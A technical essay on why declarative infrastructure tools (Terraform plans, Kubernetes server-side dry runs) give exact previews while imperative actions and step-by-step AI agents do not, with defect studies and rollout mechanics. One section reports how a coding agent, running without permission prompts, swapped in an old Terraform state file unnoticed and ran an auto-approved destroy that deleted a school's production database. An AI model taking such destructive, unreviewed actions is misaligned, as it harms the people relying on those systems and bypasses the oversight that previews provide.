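# Why declarative desired-state systems permit exact previews and imperative actions do not

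## What do a preview, a declared state and an imperative action mean?

Before a tool changes a computer system, it can print a preview, which is a report of what the change will do. An engineer who wants to alter a company's servers, networks or databases can read the preview, pass it to a colleague for approval, and then let the tool go ahead or stop it. Previews are routine in infrastructure as code, the practice of describing computing equipment in text files and having a tool make the equipment match. Scripts and AI agents instead issue commands one after another, and a comparable preview of what they will do is often hard to get and sometimes impossible. This difference now matters in practice because agents have started to do this kind of work. Chen (2026), in *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era*, describes them as "becoming active participants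 in infrastructure delivery and operations".

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon et al., 2026) makes the usual distinction between declarative tools, which take a description of the end state and work out the actions, and imperative tools, which take the exact sequence of commands. Ansible's *Glossary* gives "put me in California" as an example of a declarative instruction. The route depends on where the traveller starts, and a traveller already in California need not move. The imperative counterpart would be something like "drive 300 miles west", which gets the traveller to California only from some starting points.

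### One task, two instructions

Suppose a company wants three web servers of a certain type and has two. Ansible, a tool for configuring machines, has a module for renting servers from Amazon that accepts the request in either form. According to Ansible's *amazon.aws.ec2_instance module*, the setting `exact_count` gives the number of servers that should be running, and the module launches or terminates servers to reach it. The setting `count` gives a number to launch, and it results in "always launching new instances". What each one does depends on how many servers the module finds:

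| Running beforehand | `exact_count: 3` | `count: 1` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | launches one, leaving 3 | launches one, leaving 3 |
| 3 | does nothing, leaving 3 | launches one, leaving 4 |
| 5 | terminates the two oldest, leaving 3 | launches one, leaving 6 |

With two servers running, both instructions have the same effect the first time they run, but not the second. If *n* servers are running, the declaration calls for a change of 3 − *n*, so the result is always three servers. The script "add a server" always adds one, leaving *n* + 1 servers after one run and *n* + *k* after *k* runs. Unlike the script, the declaration is idempotent, which means that performing it repeatedly gives the same result as performing it once.

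Anyone who knows that two servers are running, and that nobody else is changing them, can predict that the imperative command "add a server" will leave three. A declaration such as "three servers" gives the tool a target. The tool has to subtract the current number from that target anyway to find out what to do, and the result ("add one") is the preview.

By default, the module counts only running servers with a matching name tag, base image and subnet, so it leaves out stopped servers and those in other subnets. "Two exist" therefore means that two matching servers exist, and the preview takes only those into account.

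### The terms

The *desired state*, or declared state, describes how things should be once the change is complete, such as having three servers. It contains no steps. The *prior state* is the tool's record of how things were when it last read them, such as having two servers, and it can be out of date. The *difference* is whatever separates the two states. A *plan* is the set of operations that would remove the difference, and to *apply* the plan is to carry out those operations. Terraform, an infrastructure tool from HashiCorp, follows this order closely. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of existing objects, compares the configuration with the prior state, and proposes changes that should make the objects match the configuration. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* lists the possible changes as create, update and destroy.

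An *imperative action* is a command whose result depends on the conditions when it runs. Examples are "add a server", "send this email" and "delete every file older than a month".

An *observation-dependent action* is one that a person or program chooses or fills in using the result of an earlier action. The result may supply a detail, as when a script launches a server, reads the address that Amazon assigned to it, and passes the address to the program that distributes traffic. It may also determine which action comes next, as when the script tests the new server, keeps it if the test passes, and otherwise deletes it and tries a larger type. Ansible supports both, because a task can store its result under a name for later tasks to use as a value or a condition. Declarative tools put a placeholder called an unknown value in the plan when an address is not yet known, but it is less obvious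 what placeholder could represent a step that has not yet been chosen.

### What the tools manage

Terraform manages rented infrastructure, such as virtual machines, networks and access rules, through cloud providers' programming interfaces. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts Terraform's market share at 62% in 2025. It distinguishes three representations of the same infrastructure: the configuration files that engineers write, the state file in which Terraform records what it manages, and the remote state, which can be read from the cloud provider one resource at a time. Kubernetes manages programs that run in containers across a cluster of machines. Each Kubernetes object has a `spec` field that describes its desired state. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares the programs that act on this field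 to a thermostat, which keeps working to bring a room to the set temperature. Ansible manages the packages, files and services on the machines themselves. Its playbooks are ordered lists of tasks, each of which calls a module. Ansible's guide to playbooks says that most modules, but not all, check whether the desired final state already holds and stop if it does, so Ansible is partly declarative and partly imperative.

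Kubernetes also offers both imperative and declarative styles. A user can type a command that creates an object directly, or keep a directory of files and let the tool detect which objects it must create, update or delete. The user can list the differences before applying them only when using the files. The Kubernetes guide to managing objects lists as one drawback of imperative commands that they "do not integrate with change review processes".

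A tool's programming language doesn't reliably show whether the tool is declarative or imperative. Tarasova and colleagues class the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK) as imperative because engineers use it by writing code in ordinary languages such as Python, with loops and conditions. But that code produces a template, a file listing the desired resources, for CloudFormation, Amazon's own declarative service. The loops finish before deployment begins. For previews, then, the CDK and CloudFormation together form a declarative system with an imperative authoring tool in front of it. The tests in *SWE-InfraBench* rely on this when they check the template without deploying it.

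Willison (2025) quotes Hannah Moran of Anthropic, who defined AI agents at a conference as "models using tools in a loop". The model is a large language model, and a tool is any operation that the surrounding software lets it call, such as searching a mailbox, running a shell command or issuing a refund. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or ends the task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers set the path in code beforehand, and recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Almost every action of a step-by-step agent is therefore observation-dependent, which is the reason for using one.

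Designers have begun to label tools by their effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses four labels: pure tools compute a result from their arguments alone, read tools look at the state without changing it, write tools make correctable changes, and destructive tools make irreversible ones. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses three, and its "commit" tools, whose effects are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own scope, always require a preview. Such labels are useful for deciding when to stop and ask, but requiring a preview does not provide a way to compute one.

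### Three meanings of "exact"

People who call a preview exact may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

1. It gives the exact list of operations: create one server, change nothing else.
2. It gives the exact resulting values inside the model: afterwards there will be three servers, each of this type, with this image and these tags.
3. It gives the exact consequences in the world: the new server will start, the website will speed up, no customer will notice.

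A preview can list the operations exactly but lack some values, such as the address Amazon will assign to a new server. It can also show the right final number of servers but the wrong operation. Suppose a preview on Monday shows that Ansible will add one server to reach three. A colleague starts a matching server by hand on Tuesday, so when Ansible runs with `exact_count: 3` on Wednesday, it launches nothing. HashiCorp tells Terraform users to check the final plan again before applying it, because outside changes can make the effect differ from an earlier preview.

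No tool can preview exactly what will happen in the world. A preview comes from comparing two descriptions, before anyone has asked the provider for a server. The request may fail, or the server may start and then crash under load. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* states that a change set, CloudFormation's name for a preview, does not guarantee that the update will succeed. Amazon checks for common causes of failure when it creates the change set, such as syntax errors, name conflicts and quota limits, but conditions at run time can still make the update fail. Ansible's *Glossary* says that check mode, its dry run, does not account for unexpected command failures or "cascade effects", and that the same is true of similar modes in other systems. A fair comparison between Terraform and an AI agent therefore cannot fault the agent for failing to predict real-world outcomes,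 which Terraform does not predict either. The comparison has to be about operations and about values inside a model.

An exact preview can also be hard to read. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a mismatch between the unit of change and the unit of understanding. If an agent fills two thousand cells with one formula, a list of the two thousand new values is exact, but a person checking it has to reconstruct the formula from the numbers. The paper's remedy is to show the formula, its inputs and its range for inspection.

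### Three conditions

A preview that is exact about operations and values seems to need three things:

1. Every effect that counts belongs to the model.
2. The tool can read the current state.
3. The steps are settled before any of them runs.

The server example meets all of them. The model consists of a number and a rule for counting, Amazon's interface returns the number of matching servers, and one subtraction determines what to do. But the example doesn't meet them for an approver who also cares about the monthly bill, because a count of servers doesn't include it.

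Effects outside the model are common even in Terraform. Yang and colleagues point out that resources engineers create by other means are invisible to Terraform, so its previews cover only what it manages. HashiCorp's *Invoke an action* describes how Terraform can also start outside jobs, such as an Ansible playbook or a function in Amazon's cloud. These actions "do not affect resource state". Terraform can plan the call, but if the function emails every customer, the emails appear nowhere in the resource model. The closed-world assumption, that the model is complete, is harder to justify when the tool is an agent that can send email.

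Reading the current state can be difficult because a cloud has no central list of its resources. Yang and colleagues note that a tool must know that a machine exists before it can query it. Reading also takes time. Terraform lets users skip it to speed up planning, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

An agent's steps may not be settled before it starts. Suppose an agent has to fix a broken payment page. It reads the logs, then deletes old files if the disk is full or requests a new security certificate if the current one has expired. Until it has read the logs, nobody can list the operations it will perform, however good their model of disks and certificates.

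An approver should care which of these conditions hold, because each failure changes what their approval covers. When effects lie outside the model, every line of the preview can be correct while the effect that matters is missing, with no sign of the omission. For example, Terraform's report that no changes are necessary looks the same whether or not someone has built an unmanaged server alongside the managed ones. A stale reading is easier to deal with, since the tool can read again just before it acts, but the approver needs to know whether it does. When the steps are not settled, the approver has no complete list to approve. They can approve each action as the agent proposes it, which means being there throughout, or they can approve limits (these servers, this much money, no deletions) and let the agent choose its actions within them.

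## How does Terraform compute a plan, and how far does the plan bind the apply?

Terraform's main program, Terraform Core, reads the configuration, works out which resources depend on which, and prints the plan. All the code for specific resource types, like databases and DNS records, is in plugins called providers, such as the one for Amazon's cloud. Core and a provider handle each resource through a fixed series of calls, and HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* sets out the rules for each call. Every object passed between them must fit the resource type's schema, which lists the type's attributes and the kind of value each can hold. The schemas make up Terraform's closed resource model, the fixed set of types and attributes that must cover every effect that matters, because a resource's plan can't show an effect that has no attribute in the schema.

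### From the saved record to the apply

A run starts from the state that Terraform saved at the end of the previous run. If someone has installed a newer provider since then, the provider first converts the saved state to its current schema without changing its meaning. Core then calls `ReadResource`, and the provider reads the object's current attributes from the cloud to produce the prior state.

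Cloud interfaces sometimes return a value in a different form from the one the user wrote, for example with different whitespace in a block of JSON. HashiCorp calls this normalization, and the provider should keep the old value so that a cosmetic difference doesn't cause changes elsewhere. A difference in substance is drift, and the provider should record the new value. The provider's developers therefore decide what counts as a change for each attribute before any plan exists.

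Core next merges the configuration with the prior state into the *proposed new state*. The schema marks some attributes as computed, which means that the provider may choose the value. For a computed attribute the merge rule is short:

> proposed value = the configured value if there is one, otherwise the prior value

For example, if a user doesn't choose a backup window for a database, Amazon picks one when it creates the database. The merge keeps that window, so later plans don't propose to change it.

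Core passes the configuration, the prior state and the proposed new state to the provider through `PlanResourceChange`. The provider returns the *initial planned state*, which describes the object as it should be after the change, with unknown values wherever the provider can't yet predict them. If the cloud can't change an attribute of that resource type on an existing object, the provider marks the object for replacement, which means Terraform must delete it and create another. Core prints the difference between the prior and planned states and waits for approval.

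After the plan is approved, Core works through the resources in dependency order and calls `PlanResourceChange` again before changing each one. By then the resources it depends on have been updated, so its configuration has no unknown values left. The provider returns the *final planned state*. Core checks this against the initial planned state, then sends it to the provider in `ApplyResourceChange`, the call that makes the change in the cloud. The provider returns the *new state*, which must not contain unknown values because it describes the system as it now is. Core saves the new state as the starting point for the next run.

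### A database and its DNS record

Suppose a company wants a new database and a DNS record that points the name `db.example.com` at it. In Terraform's language the request looks roughly like this, with most settings left out:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  identifier     = "orders"
  instance_class = "db.t3.medium"
}

resource "aws_route53_record" "db" {
  name    = "db.example.com"
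  type    = "CNAME"
  records = [aws_db_instance.orders.address]
}
```

The `records` line refers to the database's address, which Amazon assigns when it creates the database. Nobody can fill it in beforehand. The values develop like this:

| Attribute | Plan shown for approval | Plan computed during the apply | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database class | `db.t3.medium` | `db.t3.medium` | `db.t3.medium` |
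| Database address | known after apply | known after apply | `orders.c9x2.example.net` |
| DNS name | `db.example.com` | `db.example.com` | `db.example.com` |
| DNS target | known after apply | `orders.c9x2.example.net` | `orders.c9x2.example.net` |

The database's address is unknown until Amazon has created the database. Terraform knows the DNS record's target before creating the record, because it creates the database first and then plans the record again. It gets this order from the reference in the `records` line.

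An approver can see from the plan that Terraform will create two objects and destroy none. They learn more about the DNS target from the configuration, which shows that the target will be the new database's address, though that address is not yet known.

### The contract

HashiCorp's rules for planned values come down to four:

1. A value that the user set must appear in the plan exactly as written, or as the prior state has it if the difference has no functional significance.
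2. For a computed attribute that the user left unset, the provider may plan any value of the right type or mark the value as unknown.
3. A value known in the initial planned state must be identical in the final planned state. An unknown value may stay unknown or become any value of its type.
4. A value known in the final planned state must be identical in the new state. An unknown value must become a known value of its type.

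Rules 3 and 4 together guarantee the approver that if the plan showed a known value, a successful apply ends with that same value in the new state. For an unknown value, they guarantee only the type, so the protocol allows the DNS target to turn out to be any address.

The plan also binds the apply to the planned operation. In a HashiCorp forum thread, *Does a framework resource plan modifier run multiple times like a validator?*, a provider developer asked what happens if the provider detects only after approval that it must replace a resource. Austin Valle answered that Terraform stops with the error "Provider produced inconsistent final plan", because the planned action has changed from an update to a deletion followed by a creation. A second run then shows the replacement in its plan, where the user can approve or reject it. The error prevents Terraform from deleting a resource when the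 user approved only an update, but it may leave the run half-finished, since Terraform has already changed the resources upstream.

HashiCorp's *Plan Modification* describes a different error, "Provider produced inconsistent result", which Terraform raises when the new state doesn't match the final planned state. This error comes after the provider has made its calls to the cloud, too late to prevent the mismatch.

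Terraform Core can miss departures from the plan because it compares the objects that the provider returns and doesn't query the cloud itself. If a buggy provider planned a medium database, rented a large one and returned "medium", the comparison would succeed, and the discrepancy might not surface until the next read. HashiCorp also exempts providers built with the original Terraform development kit from some of the errors, for historical reasons, but warns that violations often cause errors downstream. An older design was stricter in one respect. According to HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle*, the apply call received the current state and the diff but not the configuration, which limited the provider's ability to alter the diff during the apply. The provider had to apply the diff as prescribed "and do nothing else".

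The number of unknown values in a plan depends partly on how careful the provider's developers were. HashiCorp's current plugin framework has a cautious default. If anything about a resource is going to change, it marks every computed attribute that the user left unset as unknown. Suppose the company later moves its database to a larger class and the address stays the same. The plan shows the address as "known after apply". The DNS target depends on the address, so it becomes unknown too, and the plan lists an update to the DNS record that will change nothing.

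A developer can avoid the false update with a modifier named `UseStateForUnknown`, which copies the old address into the plan. But the copied address is now a known value, so the apply ends in an error if Amazon assigns a new one.

The developer in the forum thread had a more serious version of the same problem. A user's plan showed that a resource would be replaced because a critical attribute was unknown, although its value was not going to change. If the provider flags a replacement whenever the attribute is unknown, users see warnings of deletions that never happen. If it waits for the value, runs will occasionally stop halfway. Valle recommended waiting, and the developer leaned that way too, reasoning that few configurations would have an unknown critical attribute whose final value really differs.

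### Unknown numbers of resources

Terraform can leave an attribute of a planned resource unknown, but it must know which resources to list in the plan. The `count` setting turns one block of configuration into a given number of resources, and `for_each` turns it into one resource per element of a collection. Suppose the company wants one DNS record for every address of a database cluster, and Amazon determines the number of addresses when it creates the cluster. The plan would have to include an unknown number of new DNS records. On a later run, with records already in place, it couldn't even rule out deletions.

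Terraform therefore stops during planning with an error. Cloud Posse, which publishes Terraform modules, explains that Terraform needs the number during planning because it always requires explicit approval to create or destroy a resource. The number may still depend on a variable. Cloud Posse's example creates one gateway server if the user has switched a setting on and none otherwise, which works because Terraform has the setting's value before it plans.

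The usual workaround for the error is to apply in stages, first the cluster and then the records. In a Terraform issue-tracker discussion that FixGraph reproduces, one user had watched colleagues work around the problem in various ways and proposed building staged applies into the tool. With this "partial application", Terraform would converge on the desired configuration over several cycles of planning and applying. A particularly complicated configuration might need three or more.

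HashiCorp has since built something similar, called deferred actions. With the option `-allow-deferral`, Terraform accepts unknown values for `count` and `for_each`, plans what it can, and defers the rest. During the apply, it keeps the deferred changes in its dependency graph but doesn't execute them. HashiCorp notes in the source code that keeping them there preserves the order.

HashiCorp's changelog already listed the option as an experiment in 2024, and it is still one. HashiCorp's release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list deferred actions among the experiments in the alpha build of August 27, 2026, and state that stable releases don't yet include them. The notes for the 1.17 release candidates in October and for version 1.17.2 of November 11 don't mention the feature, and users of stable releases still get the error.

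Deferral does work in Stacks, a layer that coordinates several Terraform components and runs on HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service. A comment in HashiCorp's source code confirms that the Stacks runtime supports deferral and the ordinary runtime does not. Kubernetes was one reason for supporting it. HashiCorp reports that Kubernetes deployments "often have too many unknown variables to properly complete a plan", which is plausible when one configuration must both create a cluster and deploy resources to it.

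When a Stack's plan contains deferred changes, HCP Terraform notifies the user that follow-up plans will be necessary. After each applied step, it runs another plan, which HashiCorp calls a convergence check, until a plan contains no changes. By default, it automatically approves only plans with no changes. According to HashiCorp, Stack runs always execute remotely, so users cannot run this process on their own machines alone.

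Deferral gives the user a series of previews instead of one. Each can be as exact as an ordinary plan, but the user has to approve the cluster before seeing how many DNS records will follow, so the cluster will already exist if that number is unacceptable.

### An approximate prediction from a best-effort reading

Terraform's plans are therefore exact about operations and known values, provided that the provider keeps the contract and the apply succeeds. HashiCorp makes a more modest claim, that the purpose of `PlanResourceChange` is "to predict the approximate effect of a subsequent apply ...". The prediction is approximate partly because some values are unknown and partly because the resource model does not always match the cloud.

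HashiCorp gives two reasons why reading the prior state is only a best effort. First, some attributes are write-only. For example, the provider can set a database password but can't read it back, so if a colleague changes the password by hand, the next plan shows no difference. Second, the cloud's API may have gained features that the installed provider can't read. If Amazon adds a setting and someone switches it on, the provider has no attribute for it, so the plan doesn't show that change either.

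A plan can also mislead about deletion, because some cloud interfaces offer no way to delete certain kinds of object. *Plan Modification* contains a sample warning for this case that the destruction will only remove the resource from Terraform's state and that the user has to delete the real object through the web interface. Without such a warning, the plan lists a destruction and the apply succeeds, but the object is still running and is no longer in Terraform's state.

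Clouds also create objects that the user didn't request, such as a default network interface for a new server. HashiCorp instructs developers to report these objects in separate computed attributes. If the developer hasn't provided an attribute for an object, an approver can't see from the plan that it will be created.

Terraform doesn't always read even the attributes that the provider can read. Version 1.17 added a `-minimal-refresh` option, which makes Terraform read only the resources that have proposed changes. With this option, if a resource's configuration still matches the saved record, Terraform proposes no change to it and so doesn't check whether the real object has drifted.

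When Terraform does detect drift, it usually plans changes that would undo it. Yang and colleagues interviewed engineers at a major cloud provider about why they change managed resources outside Terraform. During an outage, they apply the fastest fix. When tuning performance, they try many settings, and a click or a single command is quicker than editing and deploying code for each trial. While debugging, they switch on logs and dashboards that Terraform does little to support. Suppose an engineer enlarges the orders database at night to end an outage and never updates the configuration. The next plan correctly shows that Terraform will shrink the database to its declared size. A hurried approver may well accept it, because the plan doesn't show why the database was enlarged.

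Terraform reports drift separately, under "Objects have changed outside of Terraform", but this report doesn't always appear. In its protocol, HashiCorp says only that Terraform may report a change that possibly caused another planned action. Teams can use the `ignore_changes` setting to stop Terraform from reverting an attribute. According to IBM, this doesn't suppress the drift report, because the setting covers differences between the configuration and the state, while the report covers differences between the prior state and the real objects.

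Yang and colleagues built NSync, an AI system that repairs drift by changing the configuration to match the infrastructure, rather than the reverse. It reads the cloud's audit log, infers what the engineer meant to do, and edits the Terraform files. The researchers injected 372 cases of drift into five real Terraform projects. NSync produced a correct repair within three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. On a single attempt, the average success rates were 80% and 49%. The system couldn't safely test its edits on live infrastructure, and `terraform plan` was only a partial substitute, because a plan can't fully validate changes that involve unmanaged resources.

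Changes that someone makes between the approval and the apply can also make an approved plan wrong.

### Applies that fail after a good plan

The cloud may reject a request even when the plan is right about every attribute. In 2024 Qiu, Kon and colleagues, in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, traced many such failures to cloud requirements that Terraform doesn't check. For example, a cloud might require a server and its network card to be in the same region, while Terraform's schema accepts any region for either. Their tool, Zodiac, mines public Terraform code for regularities that could be such requirements, then tests them by real deployment. For Microsoft's Azure cloud, it found more than 500 checks whose violation makes a deployment fail. The researchers used these checks to identify more than 200 faulty Terraform projects and help fix errors in the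 Azure provider's official usage examples. These numbers show that Terraform leaves many requirements unchecked, but they don't measure the share of plans that fail, because the researchers went looking for violations.

Some requirements also change over time. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a Terraform template that names an outdated machine image. The template passes a linter, a program that checks code without running it, but Amazon can't provision the server. The paper's system, which uses language models to write infrastructure code, therefore deploys each template and feeds the errors back to the model.

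A failed replacement is worse than a refused request, which may leave everything as it was. John (2026), in *The Terraform Plan Validation Gap That Caused a Production Outage*, describes an access policy attached to a role that an API gateway uses. Someone adds permissions to the policy, and the plan shows, without warnings, that Terraform will destroy the old version and create a new one. During the apply, Terraform destroys the old policy but fails to create the new one. The role then has no policy, which matches neither the prior state nor the planned one. The plan listed both operations correctly, but it couldn't show what state the system would be in if only the first succeeded.

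Terraform doesn't undo the completed part of a failed run. *Resource Lifecycle* explains that it saves a partial state so that it doesn't lose track of objects it has created. The next plan starts from whatever the failed run left in place.

Errors in the tools themselves are harder to measure, and the two largest recent studies looked at tools other than Terraform. Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2024), in *State Reconciliation Defects in Infrastructure as Code*, studied Ansible. They filtered 53,195 code changes and 31,505 issue reports from its repository by keyword, and two people classified the results. This left 5,110 defects in state reconciliation, the process of comparing actual with desired state and closing the gap. The largest group, 1,866 defects, arose in managing the inventory of machines. Another 1,020 arose in querying the machines' state, and in 562 of these Ansible couldn't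 determine the state or got it wrong. In one case, Ansible called the wrong function for removing a virtual machine and treated the machine as permanently removed.

Those 562 defects, 11% of the total, are the most directly relevant to previews, since a tool that misreads the prior state will compute the wrong difference. Most of the others are less relevant than the name "state reconciliation" suggests. The researchers' definition also covers discovering machines, connecting to them and setting them up, and they counted leaks of passwords into log files. The two raters initially disagreed a good deal about which defects belonged in the set and reached high agreement only after discussing their criteria.

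Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program*, covered more tools with a smaller sample. From 24,807 fixed issues in the Ansible, Puppet and Chef ecosystems they drew 360 bugs at random, 120 for each tool, and sorted them by what the user experienced:

| What the user experienced | Bugs |
|---|---|
| A command or remote service failed, and the program stopped with a message | 132 |
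| The program ended successfully but left the system in the wrong state | 98 |
| The program crashed | 89 |
| Repeated runs gave different results or did needless work | 23 |
| The program did the right thing but reported it wrongly | 13 |
| The program was very slow or never finished | 5 |

The 98 silent failures, 27% of the sample, matter most to anyone who relies on a tool's report of what it did. In one, a Puppet module set up a password-protected database but left the file containing the password readable by every user on the machine. Users mostly discovered such bugs when a service broke. One of the 13 reporting errors was in an Ansible module that runs Terraform. Terraform had created ten servers, but the module misread "10 added" as "0 added" and reported that nothing had changed.

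More than half of the bugs (52%) depended on the state of the target system before the run, so a declaration that works on a fresh machine can fail on one that has been used before. Drosos and colleagues also found that 52 of the 360 bugs came from mishandling state, such as faulty logic for comparing current and desired state. Because of one such bug, a Chef component wrongly detected a new image and restarted a container on every run.

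It is unclear whether Terraform has similar proportions. Hassan and colleagues expect their categories to apply to Terraform because it also reconciles state. Drosos and colleagues leave the question to future work because Terraform mostly provisions cloud resources, while the tools they studied configure individual machines. Both samples consist of known defects, so engineers can't use them to estimate how likely the next run is to go wrong.

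*A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) examines defects in the code that users write. It extends an earlier classification, based on Puppet alone, to newer tools in which engineers write infrastructure code in general programming languages. The study covered 447 open-source repositories and 94 private projects from an e-commerce company and a financial company, and found the same eight categories of defect. Mistakes in configuration data were persistently common, while idempotency defects were infrequent. A preview may be most useful against configuration mistakes, because if someone has typed the wrong size for a database, an exact plan will show that size and a reader has a chance to catch it.

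### A plan computed from the wrong record

On the night of February 26, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineering. Its founder, Grigorev, has published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the school's course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them separate.

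Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Terraform reads only the objects recorded in its state, so when Claude ran `terraform plan` without that file, Terraform read no existing resources and proposed to create everything. The plan was correct relative to an empty prior state. Grigorev noticed the long list of creations during the apply, asked Claude about it and cancelled, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

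So far, the missing state file had only left Grigorev with duplicate resources. He told Claude to find and delete them through Amazon's command-line tool, and meanwhile copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the old state file. He didn't notice that Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Claude then decided that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, since Terraform had created them. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. But the old state file listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers. The automated database snapshots were deleted too.

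Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. The first-hand account points to a second mistake. Without the state file, Terraform would have built a copy of production and left the original alone. It could delete the original only after the old state file was restored.

A preview would have helped at this point. `terraform destroy` also computes a plan, and because the restored record described real objects, that plan would have been accurate and listed the production database among the resources to destroy. Nobody read it, because the command ran with automatic approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on an interview with Grigorev, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts.

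Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and they restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after its deletion. While he waited, Grigorev moved the Terraform state to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop, and turned on deletion protection both in Terraform and at Amazon. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. He reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

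## What does a Kubernetes dry run show, and what happens after it?

A Kubernetes cluster stores every object in its own database, etcd, so its users have no state file to leave behind on an old computer, which is how Grigorev's trouble started. All changes to objects go through one program, the API server, which checks each request and writes the result to etcd. To preview a change, a user sends the same request marked as a dry run, and the server does everything except the write.

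Terraform's providers predict the new values in a separate planning call. Kubernetes has less to predict because it applies the same checks and edits to a dry run as to a real change.

### From the request to the skipped write

Suppose an engineer runs a website as ten identical Pods. A Pod is a group of one or more containers that run together. A Deployment is an object that declares how many Pods there should be and which image, or packaged program, they should run. The engineer edits the Deployment's file to replace version 1.14.2 of the web server nginx with version 1.16.1, then runs `kubectl apply --dry-run=server`. The command-line client, kubectl, sends a request that goes through these stages:

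1. The API server authenticates the engineer and checks that they may change this Deployment. DevOpsCube describes how these checks come before admission control, the stage at which other code can alter or refuse the request.
2. The server merges the change into the stored object and fills in defaults for fields that the engineer left out.
3. Mutating admission controllers may edit the object. Some are part of Kubernetes, and others are webhooks, which are calls to separate programs that the cluster's operators have set up.
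4. The server validates the edited object against the schema for Deployments.
5. Validating admission controllers may reject the object but can't change it.
6. The server skips the write to etcd and returns the object that it would have stored.

Kubernetes authorizes a dry run by the same rules as the real request, so a team can't use those rules to let a person or an AI agent preview a change without also letting them make it.

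Before 2019, kubectl's usual dry run didn't contact the server. As a result, according to Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), users could miss unexpected values set by defaults or webhooks, and lists that merging had put in an unexpected order. The old behaviour is still available as `--dry-run=client`, which only prints the object that kubectl would send.

The server-side version catches some typos and misses others. If the engineer misspells the field name `replicas`, the server rejects the request under kubectl's default setting. A client that uses the server's default gets only a warning, and the server drops the misspelled field. For a new Deployment, the returned object would then show the default of one replica instead of the ten the engineer wanted. But if the engineer types the image version as `1.161`, the dry run succeeds, because the server checks that the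 field contains text and doesn't try to fetch the image.

### Side effects during admission

The API server can skip its own write, but it can't stop a webhook from changing something elsewhere. Suppose a company's webhook adds every new application to a billing database. If a dry run called the webhook normally, it would create a bill for an application that doesn't exist.

Webhook developers therefore have to declare their side effects. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, `None` means that calling the webhook has no side effects, and `NoneOnDryRun` means that the webhook suppresses them when a request is marked as a dry run. Without one of these declarations, the server doesn't call the webhook and the whole dry run fails. If the server skipped the webhook and continued, the preview might leave out an edit or a rejection.

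The Kubernetes developers had to take the same care with the built-in admission controllers. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the dry run, gives the example of the quota controller, which uses the values in a request to adjust how much quota remains. Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no side effects, but for webhooks this depends on the developer declaring their side effects correctly. If a developer writes `None` for the billing webhook, the server will call it during every preview.

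### What `kubectl diff` compares

Changes are hard to spot when reading a large object in full, so most people use `kubectl diff`. Kubernetes' *KEP-491* (2020) describes how it works. The command fetches the live object, requests a dry run of the change, and prints the difference between the live object and the dry run's result. It includes the live object's version number in the dry-run request so that both sides of the comparison start from the same version. The designers also considered comparisons with the user's file and with the configuration that the user last applied, but they chose to compare the live object with the dry run's result because this shows what will change on the cluster.

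Some values in the dry run's answer will probably differ in the real run. They include:

- an object's random unique identifier, and its name if the user asked for a generated one
- creation and deletion times, and the version number in storage
- IP addresses and ports that the server assigns to a Service, the object that gives Pods a stable network address
- any field that a mutating admission controller sets

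Terraform marks values it can't determine before applying a change as "known after apply". A Kubernetes dry run can return ordinary-looking values for such fields, so the reader has to know which ones not to trust.

A Kubernetes dry run does not guarantee the result of the later request, whereas Terraform's contract requires the apply to match the planned values. The real request goes through every stage again, starting from the object in storage at that time. A client can include the version number it last read, and the server will then reject the update with a conflict error if the object has since changed.

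Each create or update request covers one object, and Kubernetes has no transaction that groups several. A dry run can therefore fail when one object depends on another. For example, if one file creates a namespace (a named section of the cluster) and another puts a Deployment in it, the dry run of the Deployment fails because the dry run of the namespace did not save the namespace.

### One changed line, thirteen Pods

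For the engineer's new image, `kubectl diff` shows one changed line, apart from a counter that the server increments:

```
-        image: nginx:1.14.2
+        image: nginx:1.16.1
```

This is correct, but the API server has only edited a stored declaration. The work on the website begins after the write. The Deployment controller detects the new image and creates a second ReplicaSet, an object that keeps a given number of identical Pods in existence. The ReplicaSet controller creates the Pods. The scheduler assigns each Pod to a machine, and a program on that machine fetches the image and starts the containers. A dry run triggers none of this, because controllers respond to stored objects and a dry run stores none.

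The Deployment controller replaces Pods gradually. Kubernetes' *Deployments* gives the default limits: 25% more Pods than declared (the surge) and 25% unavailable. Kubernetes rounds the surge up and the unavailability down. For ten replicas, 2.5 becomes a surge of 3 and an unavailability of 2, so the rollout may run up to 13 Pods and must keep at least 8 available. It might go like this:

| Stage | Old Pods | New Pods | Total | Available |
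|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Controller adds new Pods up to the surge limit | 10 | 3, none ready | 13 | 10 |
| Controller removes two old Pods | 8 | 3, none ready | 11 | 8 |
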